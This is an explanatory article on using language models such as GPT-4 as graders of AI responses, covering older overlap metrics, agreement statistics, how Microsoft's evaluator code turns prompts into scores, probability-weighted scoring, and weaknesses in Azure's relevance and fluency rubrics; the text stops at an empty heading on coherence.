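# Using GPT-4 to Grade AI Responses: Rating Scales, Relevance, Coherence and Fluency, and Whether the Scores Are Valid

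## Why language models are used to grade text

A language model can grade text when given a user's question (the query), an AI system's answer (the response) and a written description of what earns each score (the rubric). The model, called the grader, returns a score for a single quality, such as fluency, called the criterion. Researchers call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. It became common in 2023 with OpenAI's GPT-4, and software companies have since turned it into a product. Microsoft's Azure cloud platform, for example, offers ready-made grading prompts, which Microsoft calls evaluators, for relevance, coherence and fluency.

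Grading a multiple-choice answer doesn't require a language model, because a few lines of code can compare the answer with a key. But most requests to a chatbot, such as summarizing a news article or giving advice on a difficult email, have many good responses. These may differ in wording, order and even what they recommend, so nobody can list them all in a key in advance.

### Counting shared words

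The older automatic approach was to write one good answer beforehand, the reference answer, and count the words that the response shares with it. BLEU, which dates from 2002 and comes from machine translation, and ROUGE, which dates from 2004 and comes from summarization, are the best-known measures of this kind. Both work on n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. BLEU starts from precision:

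P_n = (n-grams of the response that also occur in the reference) / (all n-grams of the response)

Each n-gram in the reference can count only once, so repeating a matching word does not raise the score. BLEU usually takes the geometric mean of P_1 to P_4 and multiplies it by a penalty for very short responses. ROUGE emphasizes recall, which is how much of the reference appears in the response. A popular variant, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

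*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of how scoring text by the words it shares with a reference can go wrong. The reference is "people like foreign cars". The sentence "consumers prefer imported cars" is a correct paraphrase but shares only one word with the reference. The sentence "people like visiting places abroad" is about something else but shares two adjacent words. The wrong sentence therefore scores higher than the correct one on both single-word precision (2/5 against 1/4) and word-pair precision (1/4 against 0/3).

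Zhang and colleagues proposed comparing meanings instead of spellings. Their measure, BERTScore, turns each word into a vector that depends on the words around it, matches each word with its nearest counterpart in the other text and averages the similarities. That helps with paraphrase, but a good response need not be a paraphrase of the reference. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) describes two people planning their evening, one of whom suggests a film. The reference reply turns the idea down and proposes something active, while a chatbot's reply accepts and mentions a film about Turing. Both replies are sensible, but they share no words, so the chatbot's reply gets a BLEU score of 0.

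Liu and colleagues also measured how well such measures correlated with human ratings of chatbot replies. Correlation ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. On casual Twitter conversations, BLEU with word pairs reached 0.36 and ROUGE 0.12. On technical conversations about Ubuntu, an operating system, the figures were 0.04 and 0.05. When they split the human raters at random into two groups, the groups' ratings correlated at about 0.95, so the ratings were consistent enough to predict. On another set of conversations, *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2022) reports correlations of −0.88 for BLEU and −0.80 for ROUGE-L, so more overlap went with lower human ratings.

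BLEU is still useful for comparing translation systems. In the 2018 translation data that Zhang and colleagues used, its correlation with human judgments of whole systems was 0.97 or higher for six of the seven languages translated into English. A source sentence determines most of what a good translation has to contain, and averaging over many sentences reduces the effect of chance differences in wording. Neither condition holds for a single chatbot reply. *A Review of Evaluation Techniques for Social Dialogue Systems* (2017) therefore called for a method that assesses the reply itself and how well it fits the conversation, which is roughly what a model grader now does.

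### From human raters to GPT-4

People can judge replies this way too, and human rating remains the standard against which researchers check other methods, but it is expensive. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, paid raters $20 to judge 20 questions, or about $35 an hour. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had several current models make 5,003 judgments each, with each judgment applying one criterion to one text. GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap OpenAI model, finished in about 14 minutes for roughly $1.80, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cost about $20. The tasks differ (Zheng and colleagues' raters compared two answers over a whole conversation), but after any reasonable adjustment a human judgment would still cost hundreds or thousands of times more.

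Human ratings are also often inconsistent. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites research finding that fewer than 5% of human evaluations in the field were repeatable. It also cites a study in which 65% of users changed their rating when asked again after a short interval. Ratings in the middle of a scale change more than ratings at the ends.

Zheng and colleagues tried GPT-4 as a grader in a March 2023 blog post comparing their chatbot Vicuna with others, and several groups did something similar in the following months. Their paper later that year was the first systematic study. It found that GPT-4 and a human expert picked the same winner about as often as two experts did, and this result probably did more than any other to make GPT-4 the usual grader. GPT-4 was also convenient, because it could explain its scores and a developer could change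 the criterion by rewriting a paragraph of English. The same year, OpenAI opened GPT-4 to all paying customers of its API, the interface through which other software calls the model (*GPT-4 API general availability*). OpenAI has since shut GPT-4 down there, on 23 October 2026, the date it gave in its *Deprecation notice*.

The 2023 paper also describes pointwise and pairwise grading. In pointwise grading, the grader sees one response and gives it a score. In pairwise grading, it sees two responses to the same query and picks the better one or declares a tie. Pairwise grading can detect differences too small to change a score, but the number of comparisons grows quickly, from 15 per query for 6 systems to 190 for 20. The winner of a comparison may also still be a poor response. Pointwise grading rates the quality of each response directly and needs only one call per response. However, Zheng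 and colleagues point out that absolute scores are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the grader model changes.

A developer can supply a reference answer with either format. The grader can then check facts against it, and a response can score well without repeating its wording. In a small test on maths questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials without a reference and in 3 of 20 with one. The reference was GPT-4's own solution, which Zheng and colleagues had generated separately beforehand. GPT-4 could often solve the problem itself but made errors when it saw a wrong answer first. Azure's relevance, coherence and fluency evaluators grade pointwise and take no reference answer, so the score depends entirely on the rubric and how the grader applies it.

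### SummEval and MT-Bench

Testing a grader requires a collection of texts that people have already rated. Much of the evidence on model graders comes from two such collections.

SummEval is the work of Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*. They took 100 news articles from the CNN/DailyMail collection and the summaries that 16 automatic systems had written of each, which makes 1,600 summaries. (Some later work, such as *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023), counts 17 systems and 1,700 summaries.) Five crowd workers and three experts scored every summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria:

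- Coherence: whether the sentences build on each other into an organized whole.
- Consistency: whether the article supports every statement in the summary.
- Fluency: whether the individual sentences are grammatical and free of formatting errors.
- Relevance: whether the summary selects the important content of the article and leaves out the rest.

Three of these names match Azure's, but there is no user's question in SummEval. Relevance there means relevance to an article.

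Fabbri and colleagues built the collection to test automatic measures, and they gave the overlap measures a generous eleven references per article. No measure reached a correlation of 0.4 with the experts' ratings of coherence. The correlation was 0.07 for ROUGE-L and 0.21 for BERTScore. Results were better for consistency, with a correlation of 0.71 for one version of ROUGE. This may be because most of the systems copied heavily from the article and so rarely added anything that wasn't in it.

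Two features of SummEval limit how much later results on it can prove. First, the experts' scores are not fully independent. After the first round, their agreement was only 0.41 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance. They then reviewed the scores on which they differed most, this time seeing each other's scores, and agreement rose to 0.71. Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge that this could have pulled scores towards the average. Second, the systems are old, dating from 2017 to 2019, yet the experts' average fluency score was still 4.4 or higher for all but two of them. A grader therefore has little bad prose to find, and the bad prose it can find (repeated words, broken sentences) does not look much like the output of a current model.

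MT-Bench, from Zheng and colleagues, is closer to how people use chatbots. It has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and coding, and each question has a follow-up. A typical one asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered all 80. Then 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers without knowing which model had written which, and cast about 3,000 votes. Each vote is one overall preference that combines accuracy, relevance, creativity and everything else, a limitation that Zheng and colleagues point out. So MT-Bench can show whether a grader picks the answers that people prefer, but it can't show whether a fluency score measures fluency.

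### Reliability and validity

A score is reliable if the same grader, or a different one, would give the response the same score again. It is valid if it measures the quality it is named after and supports the decision based on it. Scores can be reliable without being valid, as when a grader gives every response a 4.

SummEval provides a real, though less extreme, example of raters who agreed with each other but did not distinguish the criteria as intended. Agreement among its crowd workers was 0.49, which is moderate and slightly higher than the experts' agreement in their first round. Yet when Fabbri and colleagues averaged each group's scores and compared the averages, the correlation between crowd and experts was close to zero. The crowd workers' scores were also similar across all four criteria, and Fabbri and colleagues suspect that an overall impression of each summary influenced every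 score. For example, one factually correct summary contained the phrase "camera camera camera". The experts gave it 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency, while the crowd workers gave it 2.8 and 3.2.

Model graders show a similar pattern. Rao and Callison-Burch compared four of them, three language models and a cheaper classifier, on seven collections with graded scales. In all seven, the graders agreed with each other more than with the human labels. On HelpSteer2, a set of chatbot replies with human ratings, average agreement was 0.66 among the graders and 0.31 between graders and labels, on a statistic where 0 again means chance. Part of this gap may come from noise in the human labels, or from graders that are all a little too strict, and Rao and Callison-Burch allow for both. Even so, a second model's agreement with the first is weak evidence that either is right.

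Human labels don't establish validity either. Elangovan and colleagues review psychological research in which people judged statements that were easy to read as more likely to be true. A person who rates factual accuracy on a scale of 1 to 5 may therefore be partly rating how easy the text is to read. A model whose scores closely match that person's would reproduce any such bias.

### Measuring agreement

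The simplest statistic is percent agreement, the share of responses on which two raters give the same verdict. It is easy to understand and easy to inflate. Suppose that a human and a grader each mark 100 responses as pass or fail, with these results:

| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passes | 83 | 7 | 90 |
| Human fails | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

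They agree on 83 + 3 = 86 responses, or 86%. But both of them pass nine responses in ten, and two people who did that blindfold would agree often too. They would both pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the responses and both fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, which makes 82% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how far the raters got beyond that:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.22

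A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, so 0.22 is poor. It is low because the grader failed only three of the ten responses that the human failed, as the bottom row of counts for the human shows. A grader that passed everything would agree with this human 90% of the time, more often than the real grader does, but its kappa would be 0. Similarly, Rao and Callison-Burch found that always guessing the same score on HelpSteer2 matched the human label 60% of the time, while their three main language-model graders matched it between 39% and 55% of the time.

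Kappa also depends on how common failures are. If the human and the grader each pass half of the responses and still agree on 86% of them, chance agreement drops to 50% and kappa rises to 0.72. A low kappa can therefore result from a shortage of bad responses as well as from a bad grader, and kappas from collections with different pass rates are hard to compare. It helps to see the four counts of human and grader verdicts as well.

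On a scale with more than two levels, plain kappa counts a disagreement between 4 and 5 the same as one between 1 and 5. Weighted kappa penalizes larger gaps more. In the common quadratic version, the penalty is proportional to the square of the gap, so a four-point gap gets 16 times the penalty of a one-point gap. Krippendorff's alpha can also weight disagreements by size, and it can handle more than two raters and missing scores.

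Rank correlation measures how closely two raters agree on the order of the responses, ignoring how high the scores are. Kendall's tau, in its basic form, is the share of response pairs that the raters order alike minus the share they order differently. Spearman's correlation compares the responses' positions in the two rankings. If a human gives three responses 3, 4 and 5 and a grader gives them 2, 3 and 4, the rank correlation is a perfect 1, although the two disagree on every score. This makes no difference when choosing the best of the three, but with a pass threshold of 3, the default in Azure, the human passes all three responses and the grader fails one.

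The SummEval correlations quoted above compare systems by their average scores. A measure can rank systems well and still score individual responses badly, because errors in both directions cancel out in the average. A good correlation between systems therefore doesn't show that the measure is reliable enough to filter individual responses.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the responses, rather than from differences between raters or random noise. Of its several versions, the one for consistency ignores a constant difference in strictness, so it equals 1 in the example of the three responses, where one rater is always one point stricter. The version for absolute agreement counts that difference as error. In the same example, the variance between responses is 1 and the variance between the two raters is 0.5,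 so the ICC is 1 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67. A published ICC therefore means little unless the reader knows which version it is. Like kappa, the ICC also depends on which responses are graded. If nearly all of them are equally fluent, real differences account for little of the variation in fluency scores, and the ICC will be low even when the raters are never more than a point apart.

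## How a grading prompt becomes a score

To produce each score in these statistics, a language model writes a few sentences that include a number, and ordinary code extracts the number. Microsoft publishes the code that does this in its evaluation library for .NET, its software development platform. The relevance evaluator is a convenient example because nearly the whole procedure is in one short file, *RelevanceEvaluator.cs*.

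Suppose someone asks a swimming pool's chatbot, "When do you open on Saturday, and do I have to book?" and it answers, "We open at 8 on Saturday."

### The prompt

The code first checks that there is something to grade. If the conversation doesn't end with a user's message, or if the response is empty, the code records an error and never calls the grader. Otherwise it builds a prompt with two messages. The first is the system message, which holds general instructions that apply to the whole exchange. It tells the grader that it is an expert in evaluating responses and that a definition, some data and some tasks will follow. The second message contains, in this order:

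1. A two-sentence definition of relevance.
2. Five levels, numbered 1 to 5, each with a name, a description and two examples.
3. The query and the response.
4. Instructions for the output.

Levels 3, 4 and 5 use the same two example questions, one about a restaurant's food and one about a conference's topics. The example answers given to the grader differ mainly in being fuller at each higher level.

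The grader receives only the latest user message and the response to it. If the user had gone on to ask "And on Sunday?", the grader would have to infer the subject without the earlier messages. Microsoft's *FluencyEvaluator.cs* shows that the fluency evaluator has the same structure but also omits the user message, so its grader receives only the response.

GPT-4 is instructed to write a brief step-by-step analysis between S0 tags, a very short explanation of the score between S1 tags, and the score itself, which must be an integer, between S2 tags. In the swimming pool example, GPT-4 might write in its analysis that the response gives the opening time but ignores the question about booking, then explain the score as "answers only half of the question" and give a 3.

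### The settings

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each position it computes a number z_i for every token i in its vocabulary and converts these numbers into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature. At T = 1 the probabilities are the model's unadjusted ones, and lower temperatures shift probability toward the most likely tokens. The formula is undefined at T = 0, so the software instead always picks the most likely token. Microsoft sets the temperature to 0, which makes repeated runs similar but not always identical.

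Microsoft also limits the output to 800 tokens, or roughly 600 English words, which caps the cost of each call. The score comes last, so a response cut off at the limit may not include one. A top-p of 1 excludes no tokens, and presence and frequency penalties of 0 don't discourage repetition. The response format is plain text, so only the instructions in the prompt lead the model to produce the tags.

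### Parsing, the pass threshold and missing scores

Next, the code searches the output for the score. A version of the library for the programming language Dart, documented in pub.dev's *tryParseEvaluationResponseWithTags method*, uses a pattern that requires the text between the two S2 tags to be only a number. If the grader writes "three" or "3 out of 5" there, or omits a tag, the search fails and the response gets no score.

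Microsoft's *EvaluationMetricExtensions.cs* then converts the score into a rating and a pass or fail. A 5 is exceptional, 4 is good, 3 is average, 2 is poor and 1 is unacceptable, and anything below 4 fails. The swimming pool example, which scored 3, therefore fails in .NET but would pass in Azure, where the default threshold is 3. Pass rates from the two products are comparable only if both use the same threshold.

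When the search finds no score, the .NET evaluator does not retry. It rates the response "inconclusive" but does not mark it as failed, so a test that checks only for failures will let it through. An average of the remaining scores may also be misleading, since the responses without scores are probably not a random sample (they may be unusually long or contain tags of their own). It is safer to count missing scores separately and retry them at least once. Some libraries are stricter about bad output. Pydantic's *Standard Quality Metrics* describes a Python library in which a score outside the scale makes the whole evaluation fail.

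Missing scores may be more common with newer graders. Microsoft tested and tuned the relevance prompt on GPT-4o, a 2024 model that starts writing its answer straight away. But Microsoft's tutorial, *Evaluate response quality with caching and reporting*, has developers deploy GPT-5, a reasoning model, which first writes a long chain of reasoning that the user normally doesn't see. Those hidden tokens count towards the output limit. Tobias (2025), in *Ai Foundry model GPT-5-nano returns Empty response from model*, reported that a small version of GPT-5 spent more than 800 tokens reasoning about the message "hi this is a test" and then returned nothing. A developer's forum post, *Blank message Output Under Tight Budgets* (2026), describes the same symptom, with the model reaching the limit while still reasoning and never starting its answer. A grader that does this with a limit of 800 tokens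 produces no S2 tags and so no score.

These are reports from individual users, and they don't show how often it happens with a grading prompt. Still, Microsoft no longer limits the output of the library's equivalence evaluator, which compares a response with a reference answer. In a comment in *EquivalenceEvaluator.cs*, Microsoft describes this as intentional and links to three reported issues. Anyone who uses a reasoning model as a grader should raise or remove the limit.

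### Analysis before the score

Each token that a model writes can depend only on the tokens before it, so an explanation written after the score can't have influenced it. If the analysis comes first, the grader computes the probabilities for the score from both the prompt and the analysis. A grader that has just written "the response ignores the question about booking" is likely to put less probability on a 5. This is why S0 comes before S2.

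Microsoft hasn't always used this order. In an earlier version of *CoherenceEvaluator.cs*, it told the model to give a rating of one to five stars with no reasoning, and in the equivalence evaluator it still tells the model to return only a single integer.

Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, tested whether the format matters. They had GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, rate the summaries in SummEval on its four criteria. They sampled 20 ratings per summary, averaged them and measured how well the averages correlated with human ratings. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, repeated three of the formats, also with GPT-3.5. The table gives the correlation averaged over the four criteria.

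| Output format | Chiang and Lee | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Free answer to "How coherent is the summary?" | 0.43 | not tested |
| Score, then explanation | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Analysis, then score | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Asking for the analysis before the score worked best in both studies, but the model working out the problem before scoring it explains only part of the table. In Chiang and Lee's results, most of the improvement also appeared when the explanation came after the score and so couldn't have affected it. They found no significant difference between the two orders. With the free format, the model mostly replied with a bare number, just as it did when told to give only a score, yet the numbers were closer to the human ones. The wording of the request must have changed the ratings by itself. Chiang and Lee suggest, but didn't test, that a model that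 has to explain its rating tends to choose ratings that are easy to explain, and that these happen to be closer to human ones.

Hu and colleagues also tried analysis first at temperature 0, which is close to Microsoft's set-up. The correlation fell from 0.52 to 0.43, barely above the 0.40 for a score alone. The temperature itself may not have caused the drop, since Chiang and Lee averaged 20 ratings at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1, and the correlations for both explanation formats hardly changed. A more likely cause is that a grader at temperature 0 gives one whole number, while an average of several samples can fall between whole numbers. Part of the apparent benefit of reasoning in these studies may therefore come from sampling several times.

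Adding scored examples to the prompt didn't help Hu and colleagues either. The correlation fell to 0.37 with one example and was 0.49 with five. Microsoft's prompt contains ten examples, two for each level. These are much shorter and illustrate the levels rather than a complete grading, so the result may not apply to them. It is still a reason to test a prompt with and without its examples.

These figures are all out of date. GPT-3.5 was a weak grader by later standards, and results for GPT-4o show less benefit from written analysis. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had GPT-4o and three small open models score pairs of responses for which the better one was known. The grader scored each response separately from 1 to 9. It was counted as right if the better response got the higher score, and a tie earned half a point. On RewardBench,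 a collection of 2,985 such pairs, GPT-4o was right 85.1% of the time when it wrote a brief explanation first and 84.0% when it gave only the score. On MT-Bench the figures were 81.9% and 80.5%. Writing an explanation therefore raised GPT-4o's accuracy by about one percentage point, but it lowered the small models' accuracy on RewardBench.

Reasoning models reason before they write anything visible, so even a bare score comes after some reasoning, and the S0 analysis is a second round of it. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, a 2025 paper, tested small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, which can run with reasoning on or off, and reported that they picked the better of two responses more accurately with it on. Rubrics, examples, reference answers and combining several answers helped the models with reasoning off, but not enough to match their accuracy with it on.

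Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, tested larger Qwen3 models (up to 8 billion parameters) on three collections of response pairs and found more mixed results. Reasoning helped most in maths and coding, where a grader has to check intermediate steps. On questions of knowledge and safety, it helped little and sometimes reduced accuracy. In some of the failures they examined, the longer reasoning had introduced considerations irrelevant to the question. The accuracy gap between grading with and without reasoning also shrank as the models got bigger, because larger models were already more accurate without it.

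Judging whether a sentence is fluent seems closer to the second group than to checking a proof, so extra reasoning may be wasted on it. This is a guess, because both studies used small models that chose between two responses, and neither measured scores for fluency or coherence. For a non-reasoning grader that returns a single integer, asking for a short analysis before the score is still a sensible default, since it costs little and the analysis can be inspected. With a reasoning model, it is worth comparing low and high reasoning settings on a few dozen responses before paying for the high one.

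### Weighting the ratings by their probabilities

When a grader writes a 4, the other ratings usually had some probability too. Yang Liu and colleagues made use of this in G-Eval, a grading method from 2023. Instead of taking the rating that the model writes, G-Eval multiplies each possible rating by the probability that the model gives it and adds up the results:

score = Σ_s s × p(s)

Suppose that the probabilities are 0.05 for a 2, 0.30 for a 3, 0.50 for a 4 and 0.15 for a 5. The score is then

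2 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.30 + 4 × 0.50 + 5 × 0.15 = 3.75

The most likely rating is 4. A second response might have probabilities of 0.05 for a 3, 0.55 for a 4 and 0.40 for a 5. Its most likely rating is also 4, but its weighted score is 4.35. A grader at temperature 0 would give both responses a 4, although its probabilities lean towards a 3 for the first and a 5 for the second. *TrustJudge* (2025) identifies this loss of information as a main reason a grader's scores can conflict with its choices when it compares responses in pairs.

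The ratings' probabilities have to add up to 1. A model may put some probability on other tokens, such as the first word of a sentence, so the formula in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) divides by the total probability of the five ratings. Without this division, the 3.75 above would become 0.8 × 3.75 = 3.00 if the grader put 20% of its probability on other tokens. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses GPT-4o to score responses from 0 to 100 and gives the formula as a plain sum, without dividing. In its example, a 60% probability on a score of 30 and 40% on a score of 40 gives 34. Dividing would not change this result because the two probabilities already add up to 1.

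G-Eval also has the model expand the criterion into a list of evaluation steps before grading begins. The same steps go into the prompt for every response, so they aren't an analysis of any particular response. When Chiang and Lee tested G-Eval with GPT-3.5, adding the steps raised the correlation with human ratings on three of SummEval's criteria and lowered it on fluency. On a second dataset, of conversations, the steps made little difference or lowered the correlation. Chiang and Lee note that the generated steps often just paraphrased the criterion.

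Later evidence for the weighting is stronger. Wang and colleagues compared the weighted mean with the most likely rating in 120 combinations of grader, format and data, and the mean was more accurate in 92. When GPT-4o scored single responses on RewardBench without written analysis, using the mean raised its accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0%. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, accuracy rose from 72.2% to 79.3%.

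Much of the gain comes from breaking ties. Using the most likely rating, GPT-4o gave both responses the same score in 17% of the pairs, and the mean picked the right one in 72% of those. Rounding the mean to a whole number loses most of the benefit, with accuracy at 85.2%. So the method mainly helps to rank responses or detect small differences between versions of a system. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether it improves pass or fail decisions. Anyone who switches to weighted scores has to reset the pass threshold, because the example with a score of 3.75 fails under the .NET threshold of 4, whereas its most likely rating of 4 passes.

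Probability weighting also works less well after a written analysis. Once GPT-4o has written an explanation, its probabilities are largely concentrated around one rating, so the mean is close to the most likely rating. In Wang and colleagues' RewardBench test, the standard deviation of its ratings on a nine-point scale was about 0.3 points after an explanation and 0.8 without one. Across the four graders, leaving out the explanation improved accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points with the mean and 1.4 with the most likely rating. For GPT-4o, the improvement with the mean was only 0.6 points.

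The reason is that the probabilities at the score position belong to one particular analysis. Another run might have started with a different observation and led to a different rating. The full probability of a rating is an average over all the analyses r that the grader might have written:

p(s) = Σ_r p(r) × p(s | r)

A single call gives p(s | r) for only one r, so estimating the whole sum requires running the grader several times and averaging the scores.

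Averaging repeated runs is also the solution when a provider doesn't reveal token probabilities. The temperature has to be above 0, or every run will return much the same text. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) describes a typical setup, with 20 runs of the grader at temperature 1. Fewer may be enough. In the example with a mean of 3.75, a single rating has a standard deviation of 0.77. Dividing that by the square root of the number of runs gives the standard error of the average, which is about 0.34 points with 5 runs and 0.17 with 20. If the scores will be averaged over hundreds of responses, one run per response is often enough, because the random errors cancel out. More runs are worth the money when a decision depends on a single response.

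Pydantic's version of G-Eval requests one integer. According to its documentation, this gives up a little correlation with human judgment so that the same code works with every provider. Microsoft's evaluators also return one integer from one run.

### What the explanation is evidence of

Microsoft's evaluator has the grader give an explanation with each score. How much the explanation can reveal about how the grader arrived at the score depends first on whether it comes before or after the score. An explanation written after the score can't have influenced it. The grader is then writing a plausible justification for a number it has already given, and it might have justified a different number just as fluently.

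An analysis written before the score can affect it, but need not. The grader might have given a 3 without the analysis, or because of a feature the analysis leaves out, such as the response's length. In Chiang and Lee's free format, for example, the wording of the request changed the scores, but the output contained hardly any reasoning that could have shown this. With a reasoning model, the visible analysis also comes after hidden reasoning, which may already have settled the score. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) likewise distinguishes, for model reasoning in general, how important a step appears to a judge from how important it actually is.

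A developer can test whether a particular reason affected the score by removing it from the grader's analysis. In the swimming pool example, the developer deletes the sentence about booking and has the grader continue from there to a new score. If the score is still 3, the sentence wasn't needed for that score. If it rises to 5, the sentence mattered, at least once it had been written. This test requires a model that will continue from text the developer supplies. With any model, the developer can instead add "You don't have to book" to the response and see whether the score goes up. This shows whether the omission affects the score, without relying on the grader's explanation.

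Explanations are more useful for finding mistakes than for confirming that a score is right, because a model can write a sensible explanation for a bad score too. If an explanation cites a missing detail that is actually in the response, the score should not be trusted. If an explanation of a fluency score discusses whether the facts are correct, the grader may be scoring the wrong thing. Hu and colleagues first noticed GPT-3.5 mixing up criteria partly by reading such outputs. People who check a grader's work should score the response themselves before they read the grader's explanation, because the explanation may persuade them.

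## What Azure's relevance, coherence and fluency scales ask the grader to judge

A developer has to know what Azure's rubrics cover to check whether a grader has scored the right thing, and the names of the three criteria are a poor guide. Under Microsoft's wording, an entirely on-topic response can get a 2 for relevance because it contains a wrong date, and a sentence with no mistakes can get only a 3 for fluency because it is simple.

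### Relevance

Microsoft defines relevance as how effectively a response addresses a question, and includes accuracy and completeness in this. The grader sees the query and the response. In paraphrase, the five levels in Microsoft's .NET prompt are:

1. Irrelevant: the response is off-topic and doesn't try to answer the question.
2. Incorrect: the response tries to answer but includes wrong information.
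3. Incomplete: the response addresses the question but leaves out key details.
4. Complete: the response is accurate, covers everything essential and adds nothing extraneous.
5. Comprehensive: the response is accurate and complete, and it also adds relevant insight, such as why the answer matters.

Microsoft's Azure documentation gives the same levels. However, the release history in its *Azure AI Evaluation client library for Python* lists a new version of the relevance evaluator, dated 31 July 2025, with "more concrete rubrics" and less variance, so the current Python wording may differ from the list above. The prompts are open source, so users of the library can read the prompt in their installed version.

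On this scale, a response moves from 1 to 2 by being on topic, from 2 to 3 by being accurate, from 3 to 4 by being complete, and from 4 to 5 by elaborating. In an overview of its .NET evaluation libraries, Microsoft lists relevance, truthfulness and completeness as different aspects of quality, but the relevance score combines all three.

This makes averages hard to interpret. Suppose one chatbot gives 100 answers that are correct but incomplete, each scoring 3. Another gives 50 wrong answers, each scoring 2, and 50 complete ones, each scoring 4. Both average 3.0, although the first chatbot's answers need to be more complete and the second's need to be more accurate. Pass rates are just as unclear because they depend on the threshold. The second chatbot passes half the time at both Azure's default threshold of 3 and the .NET threshold of 4, while the first passes every time at 3 and never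 at 4. Counting the responses at each level is better.

Some responses don't fit any level well. A complete and accurate answer that then wanders off the subject is too padded for a 4 and lacks the insight needed for a 5. A thorough answer with one wrong date matches the description of a 2, which puts it below a vague answer with no mistakes. "I don't have that information, please call the front desk" doesn't attempt an answer, so it arguably gets a 1, even when it is the best reply the chatbot could give. Graders have to improvise in these cases and may give different scores.

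Accuracy is the hardest part to judge. Microsoft describes a level 2 response as factually wrong "based on the provided information", but the prompt provides only the query and the response. In one level 2 example, a user asks when two firms finalized their merger, and the response gives April 10th. The prompt doesn't name the firms or give the right date, so nothing in the example shows that the response is incorrect.

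The grader can check facts only against what it learned in training. That may be enough for a question about the capital of Japan, but not for one about a swimming pool's opening hours. If the pool in the earlier example really opens at 9, the grader can't detect that "We open at 8 on Saturday" is wrong. It can also mark down a correct statement about a recent event because the statement contradicts its training. A high relevance score is therefore weak evidence that the facts are right, and almost no evidence when the facts are private or recent.

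The prompt's examples show a different problem with level 5. They answer a question about what type of food a new restaurant offers. The level 3 response mentions Italian food like pasta, in 7 words. The level 4 response adds pizza and risotto and has 13 words. The level 5 response repeats that sentence and adds ten more words, "aiming to provide customers with an authentic Italian dining experience", which tell the reader nothing more about what the restaurant serves. A real chatbot might also invent such an addition, and the grader couldn't tell.

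Tuning a chatbot to score 5s will probably produce longer answers with more unsupported claims. Graders often favour long responses even when the scale's wording doesn't encourage them to. For a chatbot that should answer briefly, it makes sense to treat 4 and 5 as equally good and report the share of responses that score at least 4.

### Fluency

Microsoft defines fluency as the effectiveness and clarity of written communication, and lists grammar, vocabulary range, sentence complexity, coherence and readability as its parts. The grader is given only the response. The table paraphrases the levels in Microsoft's prompt and gives an example of each.

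| Level | Description | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1, emergent | Errors everywhere, very few words, fragments; mostly incomprehensible | "Like food pizza. Good cheese eat." |
| 2, basic | Simple ideas, frequent errors, short or broken sentences, repetition | "I like play soccer. I watch movie. It fun." |
| 3, competent | Clear, with occasional errors; adequate vocabulary; sentences may lack complexity and variety | "I'm planning to visit friends and maybe see a movie together." |
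| 4, proficient | Good grammar with at most minor errors, varied vocabulary, complex and well-connected sentences | A 19-word sentence on why environmental conservation is crucial |
| 5, exceptional | Flawless grammar, sophisticated vocabulary, complex and varied sentences, eloquent style | A 30-word sentence that begins "Globalization exerts a profound influence on cultural diversity" |

The level 3 example contains no mistakes. It differs from the level 5 example in vocabulary, length and subject, and many readers would think the level 3 sentence is better.

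The fluency scale reads as if Microsoft had designed it for people learning English. Levels 1 and 2 describe beginners' errors, which current chatbots rarely make in English. Most of their responses will therefore score between 3 and 5, where the levels differ mainly in vocabulary and sentence structure, so the score largely measures how elaborate the prose is.

The rubric's wording limits how high clear, simple writing can score. "We open at 8 on Saturday, and you don't need to book" is what a visitor to the pool wants to read, but under the rubric it is only a 3. A version closer to level 5 might be this one, which is harder to read and no more informative: "Our facility welcomes visitors from 8 o'clock on Saturday mornings, and advance reservation, while always appreciated, remains entirely optional."

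The grader isn't given the user's query, which makes this worse. If a user asks for an explanation that a seven-year-old could follow, a good response has short words and short sentences, but the grader receives it without the request that justifies that style. The grader's input also doesn't show whether the user wanted a list, a formal letter or a single word.

Microsoft doesn't describe the fluency score consistently either. In the comments at the top of the same .NET file, it describes fluency as linguistic correctness, meaning grammar, syntax and appropriate vocabulary. By that description, a plain, correct sentence would deserve full marks. The comments are for developers and aren't sent to the grader.

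### Coherence

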